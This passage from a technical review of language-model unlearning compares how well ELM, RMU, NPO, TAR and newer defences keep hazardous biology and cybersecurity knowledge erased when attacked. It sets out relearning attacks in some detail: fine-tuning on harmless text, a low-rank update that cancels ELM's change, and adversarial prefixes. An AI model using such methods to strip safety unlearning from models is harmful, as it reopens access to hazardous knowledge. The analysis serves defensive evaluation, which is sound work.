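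Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine attacks in the table exceed both limits. The 25 steps in the first row also look too low, since two passes over 400 examples at the listed batch size would take 50. The 16-step and 128-example limits do hold for a separate set of attacks in the same paper, on models trained to refuse harmful requests, and Che and colleagues may have been describing only those.

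The claim that fine-tuning undoes unlearning within 16 steps is therefore uncertain for ELM, which may have taken 50 steps to recover fully. Even 50 steps is brief, since a single pass over the 1,600 hazardous texts would have taken 200 steps when Che and colleagues trained their ELM model.

The shortest attack updated the weights once, using 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers. It raised biology accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. ELM is probably one of the six. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method built to withstand fine-tuning, can't be, because no tampering attack raised its score from 28% to above 36%. Only one of the other seven methods can have gained 25 points or less, and nothing about ELM suggests that it was the exception. If ELM is among the six, one update on text without the hazardous material restored more than half of the accuracy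 that ELM had removed.

This attack trained the whole network, so even a single step could change all eight billion weights. But 64 short excerpts from harmless papers can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology.

### Why do the two ELM results differ?

Gandikota worked on both papers, so Che and colleagues are unlikely to have misapplied ELM, but the tests differ in several ways:

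| | Gandikota and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| ELM update | Rank 4, in layers 4 to 7 | Rank 64 |
| Biology texts used for unlearning | 5,000, up to 700 characters each | 1,600, up to 512 tokens each |
| Text used in the attack | Forget set | Forget set, harmless biology or Wikitext |
| Length of the attack | Not given | 1 to 50 steps |
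| Score reported | One attack | The strongest of several |

The choice of attack text can't easily explain why the attack by Gandikota and colleagues did worse. They used the forget set, which should restore hazardous knowledge at least as well as harmless text does.

A weak attack is a better explanation, and results from outside both papers support it. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler recovered 73% of the loss in an ELM version of Zephyr-7B, about twice the 36% recovered by fine-tuning on the forget set. The two groups probably tested the same model, since Gandikota's laboratory published the one Jang and colleagues used and the starting scores nearly match. If so, fine-tuning left much recoverable knowledge untouched, and the 36% mainly reflects the limits of that attack.

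There is also a mathematical reason to expect that a better attack would succeed. ELM adds a low-rank update, BA, to each original weight matrix W that it changes, so the unlearned model uses W + BA. Adding −BA gives W again. This correction has the same rank as BA, which is at most 4 in the Zephyr-7B model. An attacker who trains a LoRA update of rank 4 or higher on the same matrices could therefore, in principle, restore the original model exactly.

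Fine-tuning may not find that update. It adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the training text, which may produce a different set of weights or take many steps to restore the knowledge. But an update that restores it always exists, so a failed attack would show only that training hadn't found one. In Che and colleagues' ELM model, the update has rank 64. The LoRA attacks had rank 16, so they couldn't cancel it exactly, but they could still have cancelled the part that blocked the answers. The attacks that trained all the weights had no such limit.

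The remaining differences are harder to assess, because nobody has varied them one at a time:

- **The base model.** Llama-3 might simply recover more easily than Zephyr-7B, but RMU gives no sign of this. Five texts from the forget set recovered 94% of RMU's loss on Zephyr-7B in Łucki and colleagues' study, while the strongest tampering attack in Che and colleagues' study recovered 70% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two RMU models had different training settings, so this is weak evidence.
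- **The size of the ELM update.** An update of rank 64 changes the network in more ways than one of rank 4, which could make it either harder to reverse or easier to disturb. Gandikota and colleagues also tried ELM with no limit on rank. That version scored 25.4% on biology, but its MMLU score fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for the low-rank version. They don't report whether it was harder to undo.
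- **The version of ELM.** LLM-GAT's *elm-old*, a set of models from Che and colleagues' project, carries the label "pre-preprint", meaning that it used a version of the method from before the ELM paper came out. The settings in its file names match those that Che and colleagues list for ELM. The models in LLM-GAT's *ELM*, the released set, date from late November 2024, after the paper. The later set may use an updated method with the same settings, but the labels don't settle this.

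A direct comparison would need the same attacks on both ELM models. Gandikota's laboratory has published its ELM version of Zephyr-7B, and the 64 models that Che and colleagues trained are available in LLM-GAT's *Model Tampering Evals*. If all nine attacks restored the knowledge equally well in both ELM models, the original test was too weak. If the knowledge did not return in the Zephyr-7B model, the next step would be to vary one factor at a time, starting with the rank. Running the same attacks on the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B would also show whether ELM is harder to retrain than RMU.

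Until then, the successful attack on one ELM model deserves more weight than the partial recovery on the other. It shows that people can't rely on the method to survive fine-tuning, whereas a partial recovery from one attack of unknown length doesn't show that the other model is safe. The evidence is even weaker for cybersecurity, where the 13% comes from a single test because Che and colleagues tested only biology.

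### Text that doesn't contain the answers

Łucki and colleagues tested the effect of the training text more directly, though not on ELM. They fine-tuned three altered versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA on different amounts of text from different sources. The table gives biology accuracy in percent, with recovered fractions in brackets. The original model scores 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
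|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 5 hazardous texts | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| After 10 harmless biology texts | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |

Ten harmless texts worked about as well as five hazardous ones on RMU and DPO, and better on NPO. Because the numbers of texts differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content, but it shows that hazardous content isn't necessary. With 1,000 harmless texts, all three models fully recovered. A longer attack can therefore fully restore knowledge that a short one restores only partially, which is another reason to be cautious about the 36% for ELM.

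RMU again did worse than ordinary refusal training. NPO was the most resistant, as it had been to several other attacks, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But the knowledge returned fully after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless texts, which suggests that NPO had only made it harder to reach.

The attacks did little harm to the models' general ability. Training on ten harmless texts lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. After training on the five hazardous texts, all three models scored 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. Each model had lost some general ability during unlearning, and this attack seems to have restored a little of it along with the hazardous knowledge.

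Łucki and colleagues describe the ten examples as unrelated to the hazardous material. This slightly overstates the difference, because the examples come from the retain set, which covers general biology. A harmless paper on viruses shares much of its vocabulary and style with a hazardous one, even if it answers none of the test questions.

General web text is a stricter test. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) took models treated with RMU or LLMU and fine-tuned them on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages. They didn't test ELM. LLMU trains a model to do worse on the text it should forget while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, in percent.

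| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, counting only answered questions | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |

After 1,000 steps of training, which took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip, every model returned to within a point of its original score or went slightly above it. Doshi and Stickland report that 100 steps were usually enough.

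Doshi and Stickland count a question as wrong if the model gives no valid answer, so a model that refuses or writes gibberish after unlearning can score far below 25%. Part of the recovery may therefore come from the model answering again. This matters most for LLMU. The LLMU version of Zephyr-7B was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, so fine-tuning may have done little more than get it to answer the rest. The RMU models were right on only 30% to 39% of the questions they answered, well below the 66% and 72% they reached after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on web text must have done more than get them to answer.

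The same attack worked in cybersecurity, raising the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 10.6% to 41.1%, compared with 42.0% for the original model. The ELM version of the same base model reached only 29.4% after Gandikota and colleagues trained it on hazardous text. The gap might exist because ELM is more resistant in cybersecurity or because the attack on it was weaker. Fine-tuning the ELM model on OpenWebText for 1,000 steps would help distinguish between these explanations.

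Doshi and Stickland also tried to make models unlearn biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles, and measured accuracy on ten MMLU subjects ranging from anatomy to virology. Unlearning lowered the scores from the original models' 65% and 70% to between 7% and 14%, and training on web text raised them to between 60% and 71%. Only the RMU version of Zephyr-7B stayed clearly below its original score, at 59.9%. Web pages do include some biology, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the models ten subjects from scratch.

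### Why harmless text can work

Doshi and Stickland suggest that unlearning adds a filter that stops a model from answering certain questions without removing what it knows. If so, an attacker only has to weaken the filter to recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless text can do this if the filter interferes even slightly with the model's predictions on that text.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose unlearning adds a single switch of strength s, with s = 0 in the original network. On any passage, the switch disturbs the model's predictions in proportion to h, which measures how much the passage resembles the hazardous material. The extra prediction loss that it causes is then roughly

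½(s × h)²

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving s a little in the direction that reduces it. The slope of this loss with respect to s is s × h², so with a step size of r, one step changes s to

s × (1 − r × h²)

The table uses r = 0.5 and invented values of h.

| Training text | h | Fall in s at each step | Steps to halve s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.0 | 50% | 1 |
| Harmless biology | 0.3 | 4.5% | 15 |
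| General text | 0.1 | 0.5% | 138 |

Harmless biology text activates the switch slightly, which makes the model's predictions worse, so training turns the switch down. The same switch blocks the hazardous answers, so they return too, even though they appear nowhere in this calculation. They return faster when the training text looks more like the hazardous material.

This account depends on three conditions. The knowledge must still be in the weights, or weakening the switch would reveal nothing. The suppression must also affect harmless text, or training on that text would have no error to correct. Finally, nothing must maintain the suppression during the attack. An attacker can easily meet this last condition by leaving out the loss that created the suppression.

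RMU also suppresses knowledge of neighbouring subjects, since it reduced Zephyr-7B's score on introductory virology to about chance. ELM lowers scores on neighbouring subjects too, though Gandikota and colleagues report a smaller drop on Zephyr-7B than RMU causes. Training on harmless biology should therefore weaken ELM's suppression as well, though perhaps more slowly than RMU's. A single training step restored knowledge suppressed by six methods, which would fit this prediction if ELM is one of them.

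Wikipedia text should work less well on ELM. Che and colleagues used Wikitext both as the retain set when they trained the unlearned models and as the harmless general text in the attack. ELM's retain loss had already trained the model to predict such text as the original did, so the attack would have little error to correct and h would be close to zero. If Wikitext restored little of ELM's knowledge, that would reflect the choice of text more than ELM's resistance to ordinary fine-tuning. OpenWebText would be a fairer test because it was not used in the unlearning.

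Fine-tuning may also restore the knowledge without spillover. Training on any text shifts many weights slightly, which could accidentally disrupt a fragile edit while leaving intact the facts that the network stores more robustly. Across Che and colleagues' 65 checkpoints, fine-tuning on Wikitext tended to succeed on the same ones as pruning, which deletes weights, and the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. These attacks have little in common except that each disturbs the network or its input without supplying any hazardous biology, and a fragile edit would be vulnerable to all of them.

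The researchers reduced the results of all 11 attacks to three underlying factors, which together explained 89% of the variation. The main factor separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. So the subject of the text seems to affect how the attack works, even when harmless text is enough for it to succeed.

### Consequences for people who share or host models

Recovery from harmless text means that someone could undo unlearning by accident. A laboratory might fine-tune an unlearned model on its own harmless papers and, without anybody noticing, end up with a model that answers hazardous questions again. The results make this a realistic concern for RMU, and also for ELM if the single-step result includes ELM.

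If a service lets customers fine-tune a model, checking the uploaded texts for dangerous content would not stop this attack, because the texts contain none. The provider could run unlearning again after each customer's training, as Li and colleagues proposed, or test every fine-tuned model on hazardous questions before making it available.

Fine-tuning is also a useful test for models that nobody outside the company can retrain. On 64 of the 65 checkpoints, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also compared it with the secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and it recovered at least as much on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning also took little compute, needing at most a few dozen training steps, while each GCG search ran the model thousands of times.

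ELM's results show why such a test is worth running. The five prompt attacks reached 38%, which might have looked reassuring for a closed model, but the score rose to 71% after tampering, a sign that much more knowledge could be recovered. A prompt with the Hindi filler later drew out some of that knowledge without tampering.

The warning applies most directly to WMDP. The institute also gave the 65 models its own biology test, and the scores correlated with WMDP scores at only 0.64. A model that regains all its WMDP accuracy may not regain all its other biological abilities.

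## Does a recovered score prove that the knowledge was still there?

A score can rise after an attack for reasons other than recovered knowledge. Fine-tuning might teach the model the answers, and an optimised prompt might steer it towards the correct option without using any knowledge of biology. Experiments designed to rule out these explanations still find that most of the suppressed knowledge survives several common unlearning methods. Nobody seems to have run the strictest of these experiments on ELM, but the Hindi filler attack makes both explanations unlikely.

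### Testing on facts that the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. It has completely forgotten the date only if its weights would look the same had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

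where Y is the true answer, θ is the original model's weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that say almost nothing about each other, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
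2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

The fine-tuning can't teach the model the facts in the last group. It can only undo whatever stopped the model from using them.

The datasets were historical events with their dates, MMLU questions from subjects with little overlap, the birthdays of invented people, and WMDP. The WMDP questions had to be pruned because some were near-duplicates and others shared a template. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, though most of the discarded questions were probably fine.

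The three main unlearning methods applied to Llama 3 8B were RMU, gradient difference (training the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. ELM was not among them. For facts the model learned in its original training, fine-tuning the unlearned models brought their accuracy on the unseen questions to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

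That 88% is the accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy. It doesn't subtract the accuracy before the attack, so it is higher than the recovered fraction. If the original model scored 70%, a model that only guessed would reach 36% on this measure. A model at 88% would score 61.6%, and its recovered fraction would be about 81% if unlearning had brought it down to guessing. Deeb and Roger also report the best of several training settings, chosen by accuracy on the unseen questions themselves, which slightly inflates the result. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

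When Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on some of them, its accuracy on the others never exceeded 31.2%, not far above guessing. There is no such test of a model that never learned the material for WMDP, where the wording of the options might hint at the correct answers.

Birthdays were also the one case where unlearning seemed to work. Deeb and Roger first had to teach them to the model, and after unlearning by gradient difference or wrong answers, the measure stayed below 35%, though RMU still failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. If so, tests with invented facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

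The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, restoring some facts might not restore the others. The test did work in one case designed to be difficult. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays through the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them through the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

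### Can the attack supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many attacks put information into the model, which makes it hard to tell how much was there before. In one experiment, they made multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a set of facts about 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of these questions. The model's accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors.

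Phi-1.5 can't have learned about these fictional people in its original training because they were invented later. It must have picked up patterns in the questions, perhaps in how the correct options were phrased. The birthday questions had no such patterns because the years were random. WMDP probably falls somewhere in between, so a gain of a few points after fine-tuning on similar questions may not be evidence that the knowledge was still there.

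Their argument about prompts is weaker. The adversarial prefixes of Łucki and colleagues were about 100 tokens long, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Such a prefix can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one option out of four takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers.

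A prefix has room for the test answers, but they would have to get into it during the search. Łucki and colleagues developed their prefixes on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and then tested them on the whole set. The search had no access to the other answers, so a prefix can't contain a list of them. It could still encode a general trick for multiple-choice tests, or simply make the model answer more carefully.

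Feng and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a copy of the model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to search for a prefix that worked well on the copy. Putting this prefix in front of the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

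They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the gain is about 177 more correct answers, and the search used only seven questions. More likely, such a small model does badly on the standard prompt and knows more than its 39.9% score suggests. The result is still a problem for anyone measuring unlearning, because it means a prefix can add 14 points without reversing any unlearning. Researchers should run the same search on the original model and compare the gains.

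### Which ELM results does this affect?

The objection matters much more for some attacks on ELM than for others.

| Attack on ELM | Could it have supplied the answers? |
|---|---|
| Hindi filler before the question | No. The text has no biology in it, and nobody tuned it on the test. |
| Best of five prompt attacks | Hardly. Each prompt had to work across many questions, and researchers developed them on only 64. |
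| Solved WMDP questions before the test question | Possibly, since WMDP contains near-duplicates. |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set, in the ELM paper | Possibly. The forget set comes from the papers behind the questions. |
| Strongest of six kinds of tampering | Some of them, if it used the forget set. |

In the study by Che and colleagues, the strongest tampering attack fully restored ELM's biology score, which amounts to about 600 more correct answers. None of their fine-tuning attacks used more than 400 excerpts of up to 512 tokens. For the model to have learned all those answers from the excerpts, each excerpt would have had to contain the answers to one and a half test questions on average, and the model would have had to remember nearly all of them after a few dozen training steps. New learning may explain part of the gain but is unlikely to explain most of it.

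In the same study, no attack raised the score of the Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) model by more than eight points. If models could easily learn the answers from the texts, this one should have learned them too. But TAR trains models to resist fine-tuning and left this one barely able to write fluently, and either effect could also explain why its score rose so little.

The partial recovery in the ELM paper is weaker evidence that the knowledge was still there. It amounts to only about 160 questions, so the training used in the attack could have taught the model many of the answers. But the larger recovery with the Hindi filler involved no training, so the knowledge was probably there even if this attack didn't bring it out.

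Feng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning restores knowledge with fewer examples when it uses the same format as the unlearning, either papers or multiple-choice questions. A difference in format can't explain why the attack in the ELM paper was weak, since ELM and the attack both used papers.

A held-out-fact test would settle most of the remaining uncertainty. Someone could fine-tune the published ELM version of Zephyr-7B on four fifths of the 785 pruned questions and test it on the rest. The ideal comparison would be a model of similar ability that was never trained on hazardous biology, like the never-taught models that Kaleem used on a much smaller scale.

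### Large recoveries and damaged models

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 unlearning methods on four models and put 11 of the methods through the same relearning attack. ELM was not one of the 12. The attack fine-tuned each model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows some of their results on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The original model scores 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general knowledge, measured by MMLU without the subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

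| Method | General knowledge after unlearning | Biology after unlearning | Biology after attack | Gain in points | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 97% |
| RMU | 64.7 | 32.9 | 69.4 | 36.5 | 99% |
| SimNPO | 60.8 | 50.2 | 69.7 | 19.5 | 99% |
| NPO | 62.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 | 16.5 | 98% |
| DPO | 64.1 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 5.7 | 100% |
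| Gradient ascent | 26.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

Among the methods that left the model working, those that had lowered the score most before the attack saw it rise most afterward. Adaptive-RMU had brought the biology score down almost to guessing, and the attack raised it by nearly 42 points. With DPO the rise was only six points, but DPO had barely lowered the score to begin with. All five models ended up within about a point of the original, so the size of the gain shows how much a method had suppressed, not how well the suppression lasted. Measured by recovered fraction, all five methods failed almost completely.

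Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that its general knowledge score is close to guessing. The attack's 50 documents weren't enough to repair it, which makes the method seem perfectly resistant. A method that fails to lower the biology score can look equally robust. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, most of the methods left that score slightly higher than before, so the attack had nothing to recover.

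TRIAGE can catch such cases by measuring how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's prediction errors to each weight. It measures this separately for hazardous text, harmless text on related subjects and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent changed the sensitivity on general text by 15%, while RMU changed it by only 0.2%. When the change on general text is large, a failed relearning attack probably means that the model is broken.

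Sometimes the attack repairs a broken model. After gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, the model guessed on everything, yet the same attack raised its average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity by 16.5 points. Fifty documents are unlikely to have taught it that much, so some knowledge had probably survived. But the low score before the attack was not evidence of unlearning, because the model couldn't answer ordinary questions either.

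Smaller repairs to harmless knowledge are common. The attack raised the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 77.5% on harmless biology and from 50% to 75% on harmless computer security. These scores appear to come from only 40 and 20 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but scores also rose with several other methods. The model probably regained a whole area of knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, including the hazardous part.

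Repair of general damage can't explain much of the recovery on ELM, because ELM causes little such damage. The version that Che and colleagues attacked had lost only five points on MMLU, and its conversation score had fallen only from 0.78 to 0.76. Hazardous virology still returns after an attack, though harmless virology may return with it.

### Are eleven attacks eleven separate tests?

The eleven attacks overlap, so they provide less evidence than eleven independent attacks would. In the results of Che and colleagues, three factors explain 89% of the variation. These factors come from principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of the attacks that account for most of the differences between checkpoints. If the attacks all varied by the same amount and were uncorrelated, three factors would explain only about 27% (3/11).

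So the attacks measure more than one thing, but far fewer than eleven. A developer would do better to run one or two attacks of each kind than many similar ones. The kinds include prompt searches, changes to the activations, and fine-tuning on biology papers.

The analysis doesn't show what the attacks have in common. Their results could all depend on how much knowledge is left in the weights, or on how easily the suppression breaks. These two can vary independently. For example, a model might retain all of the knowledge even though its suppression is hard to break.

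Some of the overlap may also come from the study's design. All the checkpoints share a base model, and most come in groups of eight, each group from a single training run. Every attack was scored on the same biology questions. Other models and tests might need more than three combinations.

WMDP scores have a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own biology test, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those scores (0.64 squared). Two tests of the same ability would also correlate imperfectly, because each has a limited number of questions, but a correlation this low suggests that the tests partly measure different things. An unlearning method could therefore lower a model's WMDP score to chance and leave its other knowledge of dangerous biology largely intact.

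### What a multiple-choice score says about hazard

A high score on new questions shows that the model has information about the answers, but not that it can explain them. Feng and colleagues tested a model on WMDP biology with an adversarial prefix. Its accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its choice. When they checked its open-ended answers instead, accuracy was 26.3%, little better than without the prefix.

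Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap. Feng and colleagues compared the usual letter scores with the probability that the model gave to the full text of each option when it saw only the question. Fine-tuning restored the letter scores but not the full-text scores, especially for NPO. The model had regained more of its ability to choose the right answer from a list than to favour that answer without seeing the list.

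The answer format can even change which method looks safer. Łucki and colleagues scored all their attacks by the answer letter the model chose, and NPO withstood most of them better than RMU. Feng and colleagues instead searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model write out the correct answer, and divided the answer's length by the prompt's. A high ratio means that the model supplies much of the answer itself. On 100 biology questions, the median ratio fell from 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B to 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO, so by this measure the answers were harder to extract after RMU than after NPO.

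The main recovery figures for ELM all come from four-option multiple-choice questions. They are good evidence that the information is still in the network, since a model can't keep picking the right letters on unfamiliar questions without it. They are weaker evidence that someone could get useful help from the model, which researchers would have to test by grading written answers. The Hindi filler would be a good place to start, because it changes neither the weights nor the question.

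Even a perfect written answer would not be enough to make a weapon. WMDP tests separate pieces of knowledge, and it leaves out the most dangerous ones. Someone trying to make a pathogen would also need to plan the work, get materials and find out why an experiment had failed. A model could regain its full WMDP score and still be a poor guide to these tasks.

A low score can also mislead, because a model that guesses on WMDP might still help with a laboratory problem that no question covers. Skills are particularly hard to assess. Some of the cybersecurity questions ask what a piece of code does, which takes general programming ability. Deeb and Roger removed such questions because practising on some of them helps with the others. Their test can show whether a fact is still in the weights, but they acknowledge that it can't show this for a skill like coding.

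## Can the erasure be made to last?

Researchers have made unlearned models harder to retrain, but their methods usually reduce general ability or require much more computing. The most resistant models are those that never learned the hazardous material. Nobody appears to have combined any of these defences with ELM's novice target, though several could use it with little change. In one comparison of ELM with a newer method, brief fine-tuning restored most or all of what ELM had erased.

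### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary unlearning does not account for how further training by others might change the weights after a developer publishes them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates such training. In each round, TAR runs several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack on the current weights and measures how harmful the attacked model is. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the model would be less harmful after the same attack.

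TAR worked better than anything else that Che and colleagues tested. Their strongest tampering attack raised its biology score only from 28% to 36%, a recovery of 19%, while every other method ended at 57% or higher. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its MMLU score fell from 64% to 54%.

The damage alone probably doesn't explain the resistance. Gradient difference left a model just as incoherent (0.13 on MT-Bench), yet tampering still raised its biology score from 25% to 67%. So rehearsing the attack seems to have helped, but a defence that ruins the model is of little use to a developer.

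How well TAR works also depends on which attacks it rehearses. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default. It withstood a wide range of them, but its resistance varied when the attacker used parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a second defence, SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both susceptible.

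A model can also resist relearning simply by being bad at learning anything. TAR checks general ability only on the model before the simulated attack, so it wouldn't notice this. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, propose update-matched unlearning (UMU) to separate the two. UMU starts from a model that another method has already unlearned, with weights θ, and trains a correction E to add to them. Each round has three steps:

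1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the defended model on the forgotten answers for 20 steps, and record the resulting change in the weights, Δ, at several points.
2. Add the same Δ to the defended model, giving θ + E + Δ, and to the undefended one, giving θ + Δ.
3. Adjust E so that θ + E + Δ still can't produce the forgotten answers, but predicts retained text as θ + Δ does.

The new idea is to compare the defended model with a second model that also receives Δ. The ordinary effects of Δ cancel, so the training penalises only the side effects of E. If the defended model had to match θ instead, the training would penalise every change that fine-tuning makes, including useful ones. UMU then gives the last few saved versions a short trial on a new task and uses the results to choose which one to release.

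Li, Tao and colleagues tested this on FaithUn, a set of questions about real people whom models learned about in their original training. After unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got none of the target questions right, compared with 92% before. The researchers then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after retraining | With UMU |
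|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| NPO | 8.5% | 4.5% |

UMU models also learned new tasks better. In a separate test with invented authors, the gradient-difference model reached 82.0% on news classification after fine-tuning, and adding UMU raised this to 85.2%. When the comparison model did not receive Δ, the figure was 78.9%. For RMU on WMDP, the researchers again report that UMU reduced recovery and improved learning, with small losses in retained knowledge and general ability.

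The extra computation is modest for a small model. Unlearning 40 question-and-answer pairs took 0.55 hours on one graphics card using NPO with UMU, compared with 0.15 hours using NPO with a simpler defence. However, each unlearned model needs its own rehearsal.

UMU would train the ELM model to keep its novice-like predictions even after a simulated attack changes its weights by Δ. Its only technical requirement is that the forget loss can be calculated after that change. ELM meets this requirement because its target comes from the fixed original model, so its erase loss is defined for any weights. The existing version of UMU simulates only LoRA training on forgotten answers. It also lowered recovery when attackers trained all the weights, but for ELM a developer should simulate training on harmless biology text as well, since other methods have failed against that attack.

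### Putting the change where training can't easily reverse it

A second approach is to alter different parts of the network's activity during unlearning. Across many passages, a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others. Principal component analysis ranks these directions by variance. The first few, called dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are called minor components.

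Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. Their theoretical model gives the share of a change that relearning undoes along one component as roughly

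1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack lasts long enough to undo 95% of a change along a component with variance 1. If another component has a variance of 0.01, the same attack undoes only about 3% of the change along it.

The formula implies that a patient attacker would eventually succeed, but the researchers give a second reason why minor components are hard to restore. Dominant components carry patterns that related texts share, so training on one text helps repair the model's response to another. Minor components mostly carry details specific to individual texts, so updates from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel, doing little to restore these components. Both arguments treat the network as approximately linear, so they are more useful for explaining the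 measurements than for guaranteeing safety.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters them out of the weight updates instead. Xiao and colleagues combined these with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each MLP away from its original direction. They then attacked the models with Deeb and Roger's held-out-fact test. The table gives percentages for WMDP biology. The original model scores 64.0% on WMDP biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

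| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered fraction | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 58% | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 55% | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 23% | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85% | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 18% | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 9% | 64.5 |

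MCU alone barely improves RMU, and the large improvement comes only when CIR is added. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR. The best combination lowers MMLU by less than a point, a far better tradeoff than TAR's.

These percentages come from very few questions. The biology set has 144, so the held-out fifth has about 29, and a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the number of components to remove partly by looking at accuracy after relearning. With MLP Breaking and CIR, that accuracy was 29.7% when they removed no components, 36.7% when they removed two, and about 25% when they removed between 4 and 32. On Gemma2-9B, adding MCU to the same pair roughly halved the gain from relearning in cybersecurity, from 4.0 to 1.9 points, but in biology only reduced it from 5.5 to 5.1 points.

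ELM probably has the weakness that MCU and CIR address. Xiao and colleagues found that methods which train on output probabilities also concentrate their changes in dominant components, including when they use LoRA updates of rank 8 to 64. MCU would be awkward to add because it modifies a loss on activations, while ELM's losses use next-word probabilities. CIR would fit better because it filters weight updates from any loss, but someone would have to adapt it to ELM's thin LoRA matrices.

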